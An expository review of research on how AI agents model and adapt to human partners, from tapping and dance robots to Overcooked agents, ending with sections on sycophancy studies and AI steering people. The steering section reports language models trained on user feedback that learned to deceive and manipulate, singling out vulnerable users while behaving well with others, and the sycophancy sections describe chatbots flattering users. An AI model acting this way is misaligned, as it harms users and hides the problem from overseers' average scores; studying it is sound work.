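x″ + (αx′² + βx² − γ)x′ + ω²x = [A + B(x − y)²](x′ − y′)

The left side keeps the virtual hand swinging on its own. The term ω²x pulls the hand back towards the centre, and the terms in round brackets add energy when the swing is small and remove it when the swing is large. The right side is the coupling, which depends on how far apart the two hands are and how much their velocities differ.

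The sign of A largely determines which pattern the program produces. Without B, a negative A reduces any difference in velocity, so the virtual hand tends to move in the same direction as the person's, while a positive A increases the difference, so the virtual hand tends to move in the opposite direction. When A is negative and B is positive and large enough, both patterns are stable, and the program keeps to whichever one the pair is already close to.

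The equation uses only the person's present position and velocity. It contains no forecast, although velocity already indicates where the hand will be a moment later.

What happens if the person tries to move in the same direction while the program favours the opposite? Let φ be how far the program is ahead of the person in the cycle, so that φ is 0 when they move together and half a cycle when they move in opposition. For weak coupling without the B term, and with both hands swinging equally far at the same natural speed, the program changes φ at a rate of (A/2) sin φ. Suppose the person corrects towards moving together at a rate of −p sin φ, where p is the strength of the correction. The total is

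rate of change of φ = (A/2 − p) sin φ

The pair end up moving together if p is larger than A/2, and in opposition if it is smaller. So the partner who corrects more strongly gets the pattern they are correcting toward. The reverse is true for tempo, where the partner who corrects less has the larger influence share. When the two corrections are equal, neither pattern attracts the pair, and small disturbances can move them from one to the other.

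Real people can also change their speed, range of movement or strategy, which this simple model doesn't allow for. When Kelso and colleagues programmed the virtual partner to work against the person's goal, they saw coordination patterns they had not seen before. Some participants felt that the partner was deliberately messing with them. The program had no model of what they wanted, and its apparent intention came from the coupling.

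### Robots that follow a dancer

Dance partners also exchange information through touch. Tiffany Chen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a wheeled robot that had human-like arms. Ten blindfolded expert dancers held its hands and stepped forwards and backwards to a drumbeat. The robot moved its base according to the forces on its hands, so it adapted to the dancers rather than anticipating them.

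The robot followed the dancers with an average lag of about 220 ms, and six of the ten agreed that it was a good follower. They preferred it when its arms were stiffer and its base responded more strongly to their pushes. A delay that would be very noticeable between two pianists may be acceptable here because the steps are slow and the dancer can feel where the robot is. The task was also simple, with one direction of travel and a constant beat.

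A follower that waits for a push can't start a step at the same moment as its partner. One possible solution is to give it a rhythm of its own that adjusts to the person's. *Learning Human Rhythmic Movements* (Faurent, Desmeulles and Henaff, 2026) applies this idea to virtual agents, using adaptive versions of the pattern generators that produce rhythmic movements such as walking. Such an agent could start the next step on time, but to turn with a dancer, it would also need to predict where the dancer was about to go.

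## How much of a partner model does an AI need in a shared task?

Music and dance partners mostly have to predict each other over very short periods. Partners in a shared kitchen need split-second timing less than they need to avoid choosing the same job and leaving another undone. To avoid this, an AI could learn how people usually behave, or practise with so many partners that it can cope with almost anyone. It could also work out what its current partner can do, or predict what that partner will do next. Researchers have tried all four approaches, mostly in the cooking game Overcooked, and the agents with the most detailed partner models haven't always been the best partners.

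### Practising with a model of human play

Self-play had produced programs that beat human experts at games such as Go, but it worked badly in a simple cooking game. Carroll and colleagues explain this by comparing how the other player's mistakes affect the result in competitive and cooperative games. In their competitive example, the AI plans for a perfect opponent and expects to score 3, but the opponent makes a mistake and the AI scores 7. In their cooperative example, the AI goes for an option worth 8 because it expects its partner to choose well too, but the partner makes a mistake and the team scores 1, the worst possible result.

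Self-play also left the agents with rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for the person to serve soup from it while the person filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on everyone going round the loop in one direction. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave in.

Carroll and colleagues instead had an agent practise with a model of human play. They split their recordings of people in each kitchen into two halves and trained a simple network on each half to copy the players. The agent practised with one network, and the other stood in for the human in simulated tests. In these tests, the agent did far better than agents trained through self-play.

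The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than plain self-play (p = 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, mainly because people were testing the AI or getting in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

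People probably narrowed the gap by learning during the game, which the simulated human couldn't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept trying to carry soup along one route even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of the way.

A partner model can also do harm if it is slightly wrong and the agent relies on it too much. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program a model of its partner and had it work out the best response. The program did well when the model was an exact copy of the partner. But when the model was the network trained on the other half of the recordings, the program and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Both always chose their most likely action, so nothing broke the loop.

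The agent in the main experiment may have done better because it practised in more varied situations, rather than because it learned about people in particular. The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, which could have created this variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but later work suggests that variety can account for a lot of the benefit.

### Practising with many different partners

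Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent that had never seen a person play. They called their method fictitious co-play, and it works in three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they can settle on different habits, such as which way to go round a loop.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: one with no training, one that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent.
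3. Train a new agent with all 96 of these partners, which no longer learn.

The partners can't adjust to the new agent, so it has to learn to work with them. The table shows how many soups its teams delivered in simulated games of 540 steps, and what happened when it practised only with the finished partners.

| Partner in the test | Practised with all three versions | Practised only with finished agents |
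|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with bad partners helped the new agent considerably. After it practised with three versions of each of only four original agents, it and the model of human play delivered 8.4 soups as a team, compared with 4.7 after it practised with 32 finished agents.

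Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play twenty one-minute games with different kinds of agent. People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001). Participants earned ten cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, so they delivered about 3.4 soups per game across all their partners. They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, although the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

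One reason may be that people spent much of each game standing still. An agent trained only with efficient copies of itself has never trained with a partner that does this. This fits Roessling and colleagues' finding that a self-play agent running at machine speed did badly with people.

Varied practice beat a model based on very little human data, so the comparison doesn't show that human data are useless. Strouse and colleagues trained the practice partner for their human-model agent on half of five recorded games per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues had used half of about 16. More data might have narrowed the gap.

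It is also unclear whether the fictitious co-play agent modelled its partners at all. Its network had a memory, so it could have learned something about each person during a game, but it may have learned only a way of playing that works with almost anyone. In kitchens with two pots, for example, it used both nearly equally, as people do. An agent that does this doesn't need to know which pot its partner prefers.

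A generally useful way of playing helps less when people want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person wants to make only tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent ignored the person's choices and helped make mixed onion and tomato soups, which were worth nothing. It had trained with partners that varied in skill and habits but all sought the same reward. To help this person, an agent has to recognize what they are trying to make, which requires a goal-level partner model.

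Other researchers have tried to make the practice partners' habits more varied. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one kitchen, Coordination Ring. They scored higher with one agent, CoMeDi, than the average of 3.25 for playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The researchers attribute this partly to CoMeDi having practised several human-like conventions, and partly to it coping better with partners who depart from them. The result covers only this kitchen, but it shows that an AI could be at least as good a partner there as a skilled person.

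### Learning what a partner is good at

An agent that decides who does what has more reason to learn about its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would learn about their partners without training that directly required it.

Their version of Overcooked had two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The partners were programs that differed in how long they had to wait between actions, and a partner could be quick at one job and slow at the other. At every step, the agent could choose which job its partner worked on. It received rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for useful steps towards that, but none for predicting or describing its partner.

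The agent used a recurrent network, which has a memory called a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step. Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the hidden state contained information about the partner. A linear probe is a simple program that estimates a fact, such as the partner's speed at serving, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If its estimates are accurate on games it wasn't trained on, the hidden state must contain that information in a fairly accessible form.

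At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes that received random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent spent more time with its partner. The researchers compared the full agent with three others:

| Comparison agent | What it lacked | Result compared with the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | Memory | Fewer soups |
| Recurrent network trained with one partner | Practice with varied partners | Fewer soups and less accurate probes |
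| Recurrent network that couldn't assign jobs | Control over what its partner did | The least accurate probes of the recurrent agents |

The agent in the last row had practised with the full range of partners, yet its memory contained less information about their speeds than that of an agent that had practised with only one partner. The agents learned most about their partners' skills when they could use the information to assign work.

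But a probe can find information that an agent never uses. Probes could still learn something about a new partner's speed from the memory of the agent trained with one partner, although that training gave it no need to tell partners apart. A slow partner changes what happens in the kitchen, and an agent's memory of the kitchen will include some of those effects. The researchers also tested the probes on new games with partners the probes had already seen in training, which made the test easier.

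The agents' behaviour is better evidence. The full agent tended to give its partner the job the partner did faster. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent then gave the new partner mostly the other job, and soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested.

They also trained "blind" agents, which couldn't see their partner and knew only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. The partners prepared onions with varying competence, some acting at random only occasionally and others most of the time. The blind agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game with new partners. A blind agent that had practised with a single partner delivered 5.8, and one without memory delivered 1.08.

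Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges even in blind agents, but the scores can be explained without it. The agents without memory may have scored very low mostly because it is hard to follow a recipe when you can't see the kitchen or remember what you have just done. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, but varied practice could have taught the agents a routine that works with both good and bad partners, such as trying to collect soup and fetching onions when there isn't any. The agents would then resemble a chimpanzee that waits for the rope to go taut without knowing what its partner is doing.

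None of these experiments involved people, and the partners with two jobs always worked on the one the agent chose. A person might prefer the job they are slower at, or object to an AI that keeps changing their job.

### Working out what a partner can't do

Some partners can't do a particular job at all. A person who leaves a bulky box for a robot to carry may be unable to lift it, or may just be busy with something else. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tells these cases apart and applies what it learns to new tasks.

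The method describes the partner with a list of abilities, each of which the partner either has or lacks. After each task, the AI generates 500 possible lists and, for each one, plans how the team would have done the task with such a partner. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If most of these include an ability, the AI assumes the partner has it and plans the next task accordingly.

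In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. At first, the simulated person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. That share fell to less than 30% for a person with few restrictions and less than 5% for one with many, presumably because there are fewer ways to divide the work with a very restricted person.

In a version of Overcooked, the AI misjudged about two of its simulated partner's ten abilities after five tasks. It assigned partners fewer jobs they couldn't do, but it needed correcting about as often as before with two of the three types of partner. If you know that someone can't chop vegetables, you still don't know which of their other jobs they will do first.

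Tisnikar and colleagues also recorded 225 games played by 15 people, with restrictions on what each person could do. They ran their method on the recordings, so the people never worked with an AI that was using the method's estimates. The original method got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on the type of restriction, because people seldom followed the one plan it predicted from each list. A revised method compared each list with up to 50 plans and got between 27% and 39% wrong.

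That is a big improvement, but the method may still not be useful. Two of the three types of player seem to have lacked three of the ten abilities. An AI that assumed these players had all ten would have an error rate of 30%. The revised method's error rates were 29% for one type and 27% for the other.

### Partners that adapt back

The practice partners in fictitious co-play don't change their habits in response to the agent, but people do. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare an agent for partners who adapt, using a version of Overcooked where two players have to make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen, and the players can't discuss which salad to make, so they get stuck if both wait to see what the other picks up.

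NestRL trains agents in layers. The researchers first train a set of agents to adapt to simple partners that follow fixed strategies. They then stop those agents from learning and train the final agent with them. The final agent therefore practises with partners that respond to what it does, but it can't develop a private code with them because only the final agent is learning.

Private codes are a serious problem in this game. Agents succeeded every time with the partners they had trained with, but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad.

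Biswas and colleagues trained six kinds of agent with both ordinary and layered training, then tested them with new partners that adapt. The agents succeeded between 35% and 63% of the time with ordinary training, and between 68% and 92% with layered training. All six kinds improved, and four of the improvements were statistically significant when the researchers compared results across partners.

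One of the six agents had no separate component for modelling its partner, but its success rate still rose from 53% to 87%. So an agent can learn to work with adaptive partners without one. The scores can't show which kind of agent is best, though, because Biswas and colleagues tested each with partners of its own kind.

The agents also developed roles. Those that had learned to adapt to fixed partners usually waited until the partner's choice was clear. The final agent had practised with partners that waited, so it learned to go first. It committed to a salad before its partner in about 80% of games, and when it did, the partner usually followed. When some partners could make only certain salads, the agent picked up one ingredient and watched how the partner responded before deciding.

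In a study with 25 people, teams with the NestRL agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with an agent called PACE (p = 0.024). People also rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive. Teams improved over the five games of each round with NestRL but not with PACE.

Some of this improvement may have come from the people. If an agent commits early to a salad, a person can quickly learn to follow, even if the agent learns nothing about them. PACE had also received only ordinary training. In simulations with adaptive partners, layered training raised its success rate from 56% to 83%, so it would be useful to know how well people work with that version.

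Biswas and colleagues describe the final agent as reasoning about how its partner reasons about it. That would put it at the top of the five levels of partner model, where an agent models its partner's beliefs about it. But to succeed here, an agent may only need to learn that a partner who hasn't chosen yet tends to follow whoever goes first, which it can do without representing anyone's beliefs.

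### Telling language models to predict

With a language-model agent, researchers can simply ask it to predict what its partner will do. Szlatincsán and colleagues did this in a simulated house where a robot and a human shared tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both of them, so the "human" wasn't a real person. The researchers ran 1,000 tasks with each of four models, and separately switched on or off:

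- seeing the partner's current state, such as "walking in the hallway", while both were in the same room
- sharing what they knew about where objects were, also while in the same room
- an instruction to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own

The agents could never tell each other their plans.

With the first two kinds of information, the models' accuracy at predicting what type of action the partner would take, such as picking something up or walking somewhere, rose by about 15 percentage points on average. Even when they had the type right, their accuracy at predicting which object or place the action would involve rose by only about 4 points for the robot and 1 point for the human.

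Some of the 15 points came from recognising what the partner was already doing, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or the next one. When Szlatincsán and colleagues counted only the next action, the best model got its type right about 35% of the time. In a separate test of two of the models, the best result was only 46%, even when both agents knew where everything in the house was.

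Did better prediction help with the tasks? The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which completed the most tasks of the four models.

| Information available | Tasks completed without predicting | Tasks completed when told to predict | Partner's action type correct (robot's predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.3% | 75.2% | 27.9% |
| Shared object locations | 82.2% | 75.6% | 37.1% |
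| Partner's current state | 83.6% | 78.4% | 43.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% |

The instruction to predict did less harm as DeepSeek's predictions improved, but it never helped. Across the four models, it lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The relationship between accuracy and harm was weaker for Gemini and absent for the two Llama models.

A wrong prediction can make an agent leave a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to put away a cup. The task fails if it wrongly leaves the cup to its partner, while the two only lose a little time if both go for it. If failing is three times as bad as duplicating the work, the agent should leave the cup only when it is more than 75% sure that the partner will take it. These models were much less accurate than that, especially when predicting objects. The results fit this explanation,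 since agents that had to predict usually duplicated less work but completed fewer tasks.

The instruction may also have hurt by distracting the models, since it made the prompts longer and came with a list of everything the partner could do. Stronger models might predict better than these four. But a copy of itself might be unusually easy for a language model to predict, because the model can base its prediction on what it would do in the same position, so a person could be harder to predict.

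Seeing a partner's state and sharing object locations helped the agents more than prediction did. When DeepSeek could see its partner's state, unnecessary rearrangements fell from 38% to 28% of its actions. When the agents shared object locations instead, they finished in 23% less time. But the success rate of the smallest model, Llama 8B, fell from 61% to 54% when it had shared locations but no view of its partner's state. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that it couldn't infer why objects had suddenly appeared in new places.

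### Theory of mind with real people

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. In *Bridging the Gap*, Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues argue that to benefit fully from theory of mind, an AI should model both the person's knowledge and skills and what the person thinks the AI knows and can do. They also argue that each partner should be able to see and correct the other's model. The paper doesn't test these claims.

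Ashktorab and colleagues review studies with people that support parts of the argument. In a word game studied by Gero and colleagues, people lost more often when they overestimated their AI partner and won more often when they understood it accurately. This is evidence that people need a good model of the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI needs a model of them.

Westby and Riedl came closer to testing an AI's model of people. They built a program that used Bayesian reasoning to estimate team members' beliefs from their messages. They evaluated it with 145 people in teams of five, on a task where different members held different information. The program's estimates predicted how well teams did. People also tended to undervalue useful but ambiguous information from their teammates, so a program that tracked who knew what might help. However, predicting how well a team will do is easier than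 improving it, and this program wasn't a language model.

A language-model partner may have less to infer, because people can tell it what they want. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which the person can pause the game to type to the AI, or speak to it while playing, and the AI can reply. Someone who wants only tomato soup can say so, which is probably more reliable than leaving the AI to infer it from what they pick up.

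It is harder to say whether a language model should also reason about what the person believes. Good scores on written theory-of-mind tests don't show that it should, because models can infer a mental state and still fail to apply it, as Gu and colleagues found in work cited by Szlatincsán and colleagues. A direct test would compare how people work with the same language model when it does and doesn't model their beliefs. None of the studies described here made that comparison with real people.

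### Which level did each task need?

An agent can have a more detailed partner model than its task requires, so the table lists the lowest level that seems to have been enough in each task.

| Task | What seems to have been enough | Tested with real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked with one recipe | Possibly no model of the particular partner, after varied practice | Yes |
| Overcooked with a partner who wants only tomato soup | The partner's goal | One reported failure without it |
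| Assigning jobs to fast and slow partners | The partner's abilities | No |
| Avoiding jobs a partner can't do | The partner's abilities | Only on recorded games |
| Choosing a salad without talking | The partner's next action, including whether they will follow | Yes |
| Household tasks with language models | The partner's current state, with no forecast | No |

The evidence is strongest for Overcooked with one recipe, where an agent that had only practised with other programs worked well with more than a hundred people. It is weakest for the two tasks that depended on abilities. People's skills surely differ, but no experiment here shows that an AI can learn what a real person can do quickly enough to help them during a task.

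None of the tasks clearly needed a model of the partner's beliefs, perhaps because the partners rarely had reason to misunderstand each other. In most of the Overcooked experiments, both players could see the whole kitchen and wanted the same soup. Beliefs matter more when one partner has missed something. If a robot moves the plates to a new cupboard while someone is in another room, that person will look in the old one, but a robot that models only the person's goal will expect them to go to the new one. Even then, telling the person where the plates are might work better than predicting where they will look.

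## When does adapting to a person become mirroring or steering them?

Better prediction makes an AI more able to help people and to steer them. A robot that can predict where someone will look for the plates can save them a wasted walk. It could also use that prediction to steer them to a particular room, for example by leaving the plates there.

Influence share, the fraction of the joint outcome that one partner determines, helps distinguish adapting to a person from mirroring or steering them. If an AI's share is close to zero, the person mostly gets their own input back, which is mirroring. An AI with a share close to one decides the outcome, and it is steering if it also chooses its actions for their effect on the person. A metronome sets the whole tempo but doesn't steer the listener, because it doesn't predict how they will respond.

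### A beat that copies the last tap

Over-adaptation is easiest to see in tapping. Suppose a virtual partner has a period of 500 ms and fully corrects each asynchrony. If Ann taps 40 ms after its tone, it waits 540 ms before the next tone, which is exactly 500 ms after her tap. Whatever the asynchrony, the program repeats Ann's last tap one period later. If she taps late by accident, it shifts the beat by the same amount.

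In one experiment, 16 people tapped with programs that corrected none, a quarter or all of each asynchrony, then rated how much their tapping had influenced the rhythm. The participants corrected about a third of each asynchrony, so by the influence-share formula they determined about 43% of the tempo with the program that corrected a quarter and 75% with the one that corrected all. Yet they felt they had less influence with the program that corrected all, although they didn't find it harder to tap with.

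The two-partner rule suggests that this happens because the person and the fully adaptive program together correct each error by about 1.33 times its size, so they overshoot and the beat jumps about. The person has trouble telling which jumps she caused, especially if both partners make the same sound. People felt less at one with the fully adaptive program when its drum sound matched theirs than when the two sounds differed.

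The experiment was small, and the experimenters had also asked people to keep the original tempo, so an unsteady beat may have felt like a loss of control for that reason alone. Informal reports are consistent with the result, however. *Temporal Over-Adaptation and the Sense of Agency in Rhythmic Joint Action*, by Csikyová, Wolf and Sebanz, describes early tests of an app that helps musicians practise with virtual partners. Programs that corrected more than half of the timing difference were among the most annoying, and people reported unusual confusion and irritation. If a person corrects 0.4 of each error, the pair starts to overshoot when the program corrects more than 0.6, so the complaints begin roughly where the rule predicts. The paper proposes a proper experiment to compare average and high rates of correction.

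People can also feel more control than they have. When they move in synchrony with someone, they tend to feel partly responsible for the other person's movements and feel that the other person is partly responsible for theirs. A person's sense of control therefore doesn't reliably show who is determining the outcome.

### Where the analogy with opinions breaks

Influence share can be extended to a numerical opinion. If someone changes their estimate after hearing the AI's, the AI's share is

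(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If Ann expects a repair to cost £400, the AI estimates £600 and she settles on £500, the AI's share is 0.5. Researchers who study advice call this measure the weight of advice.

But an opinion, unlike a tempo, can be true or false. If Ann prefers a tempo of 500 ms and her partner prefers 480 ms, 490 ms is a reasonable compromise. If Ann thinks her train leaves at 9:30 and the AI has the correct time of 9:00, she will miss it if they settle on 9:15. Here the AI's share should be one, and an AI that gave way to seem cooperative would be a bad partner. A high share is a warning sign only when the AI has no better evidence than the person, or when the matter is one of taste or values.

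The formula also fails when the AI agrees with the person. If she keeps her estimate, both differences are zero, so the share is undefined. Agreement can still make her more certain. An AI that echoes her opinion can seem to confirm it independently, whereas a program that echoes a tapper's timing gives her no reason to think her tempo is correct.

### Agreement that looks like evidence

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them more than is warranted. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Ann has a hypothesis and asks an AI for examples that bear on it. The AI could choose its examples in two ways:

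impartial AI: example drawn from P(example | how the world really is)

sycophantic AI: example drawn from P(example | Ann's hypothesis is true)

If Ann believes the AI is impartial, she will treat each example as independent evidence. Suppose she is 70% sure of a false hypothesis, and each example the AI gives her is four times as likely under that hypothesis as under the true one. By Bayes' rule, one example makes her 90% sure and three make her more than 99% sure. Ann isn't biased in favour of her own view, and her only mistake is about where the examples came from.

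Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such people makes no progress on average. If each person's chance of proposing a hypothesis is proportional to how probable they think it is, the evidence they get back reproduces the spread of beliefs they started with.

They then tested 557 people on a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another three numbers that fitted the rule.

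| How the chatbot chose the numbers | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with an instruction to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no instruction about style | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the chatbot that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Someone who thinks the rule is "add two each time" learns nothing from seeing 8, 10, 12, but may feel more sure of the rule.

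It is less clear that flattery caused the ordinary chatbot's poor result. People found the rule about twice as often with the chatbot instructed to be agreeable, though flattery should have made them find it less often. The ordinary chatbot may have simply continued the obvious pattern. Contradicting people's guesses rather than confirming them also made no significant difference (p = 0.14). The clearest result is that people did much better when the evidence didn't depend on what they already thought, although the group given random numbers also had the most people who didn't finish.

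### Advice about other people

Agreement may do more harm in a personal conflict, where nobody can look up the answer and the AI has heard only one side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

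In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight turns, people who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

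One possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the non-sycophantic model did, as Cheng and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint of the same research.

The experiment doesn't show how much the sycophantic model changed people's minds, because no group made the judgement without an AI. Some of the one-point difference could come from the other model persuading people that they were partly at fault. The difference would still matter to the other person in the conflict, but it's harder to tell how much of it came from sycophancy distorting people's judgement and how much from criticism improving it.

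Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

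That is a small difference, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But it shows that an AI can affect one outcome while having almost no influence on another. A chatbot that doesn't change someone's opinion of a quarrel may still change how satisfying they find their friends.

### Sycophantic advice can still be useful

The best evidence against the worry about mirroring comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or what someone's tax bill would be. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or first chatted with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots had instructions meant to mimic a typical consumer chatbot, and one was also told to help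 people feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leaning than people who decided alone, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, and its effect did not differ significantly from having no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the results, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

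Biased advice can have a moderating effect. Suppose there are five good reasons to invest and five not to. Ann is leaning towards investing and has thought of three reasons for it and one against. The AI gives her three reasons for and two against, without knowing which ones she has thought of. On average, 1.2 of its reasons for investing and 1.6 of its reasons against will be new to her, so the share of her reasons that favour investing falls from 75% to about 62%. This happens even though the AI gives more reasons for investing than against, because she is more likely to have already thought of the reasons for it.

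This would also explain why the results differ from those on personal conflicts. A chatbot can add a great deal to someone's understanding of a tax table, but its only information about Ann's quarrel is what she tells it. The available experiments don't test that explanation directly. Politics may fall between these two cases. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models had no such effect, and only models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

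Researchers also disagree about whether people want sycophancy. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three chatbots and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But Ibrahim and colleagues offered neutral and challenging alternatives, while Conlon and Schwardmann's alternative was already fairly agreeable. People may like some agreement but dislike too much, just as they dislike a tapping partner who corrects every error in full.

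A shift away from a person's first leaning isn't always an improvement. When a question has no correct answer, such as how much to give to a stranger, a chatbot that moves everyone towards the middle makes their choices more alike. That is evidence that the chatbot is influencing people rather than only mirroring them.

### Choosing actions for their effect on a person

A planning program can steer someone without any special instruction to do so. It only has to predict that the person's action will depend on its own. If r is the robot's action and h is the person's, the difference is

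planning around a person: choose r to maximise value(r, h), with h fixed at the predicted action

planning through a person: choose r to maximise value(r, h(r)), where h(r) is the predicted response to r

Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues applied this idea in 2016 to a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They could turn the table either way, but one way was better for the team, and the person didn't know this in advance. The robot couldn't directly observe how willing the person was to change, so it estimated this from what the person did when the two disagreed. If the person seemed adaptable, the robot held out for the better way. If not, it gave in to keep their trust.

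A similar calculation works with invented numbers. The pair have ten tables to move. They score 10 for each table if both use the better way, 6 if both use the person's way, and nothing if they disagree. If the robot gives in at once, they score 60. If it holds out for one table, they score nothing for that table, then 90 for the other nine if the person switches, or 54 if the person refuses and the robot gives in. So holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the person will switch is above one in six.

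Suppose half of all people are adaptable and have an 80% chance of switching after each disagreement, while the rest have a 10% chance. The robot initially estimates a 45% chance that the person will switch, so it holds out. After one refusal, its estimate falls to 23%, which is just high enough to make a second attempt worthwhile. After two, it falls to 13% and the robot gives in for good.

With only two tables to move, the robot should give in immediately. Even if the person were certain to switch after one disagreement, the team would earn only 10 points, compared with 12 for using the person's way both times. The longer a partnership will last, the more a planner gains by changing the person early. That could matter for an AI assistant that someone uses every day for years.

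In experiments with people, this robot's teams were more effective than teams that used cross-training, in which the person and the robot practise each other's roles. People rated the robot's performance and their trust in it about as highly as with cross-training. The robot's influence was fairly benign, since both partners wanted the table out of the room and the person could always refuse.

The researchers had hand-written the robot's model of how people adapt. Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan showed in 2023 that an agent can instead learn to influence people through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded games and doesn't try anything out on people. The recordings showed pairs of people playing Overcooked, often badly, and none showed one player successfully influencing the other. The agent still learned to lead its partner to play better, even on new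 tasks, by combining pieces of different games. When it also modelled the person's behaviour, it could influence their strategy as well as their next action.

Developers therefore can't rule out steering by keeping examples of it out of the training data. An agent may learn to steer people whenever the data show how people respond and its reward depends on what they do. Agents with more control over a partner may also know more about them. The Overcooked agents, for example, learned most about their partners' speeds when they could assign the jobs.

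Whether adapting to a person becomes steering them depends on what the model is rewarded for. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the others, which would make the problem hard to find in an average score.

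The same behaviour can be both mirroring and steering. A model that repeats a user's opinion to earn a good rating has little influence on the opinion, but it is steering the rating.

### Who leads when a person and an AI develop an idea

Ordinary design choices can also determine how much influence an AI has. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In the model-led version, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 developed it in one step. In two human-led versions, people developed the idea themselves, while the model offered suggestions in one and analogies and questions in the other. The remaining participants used an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

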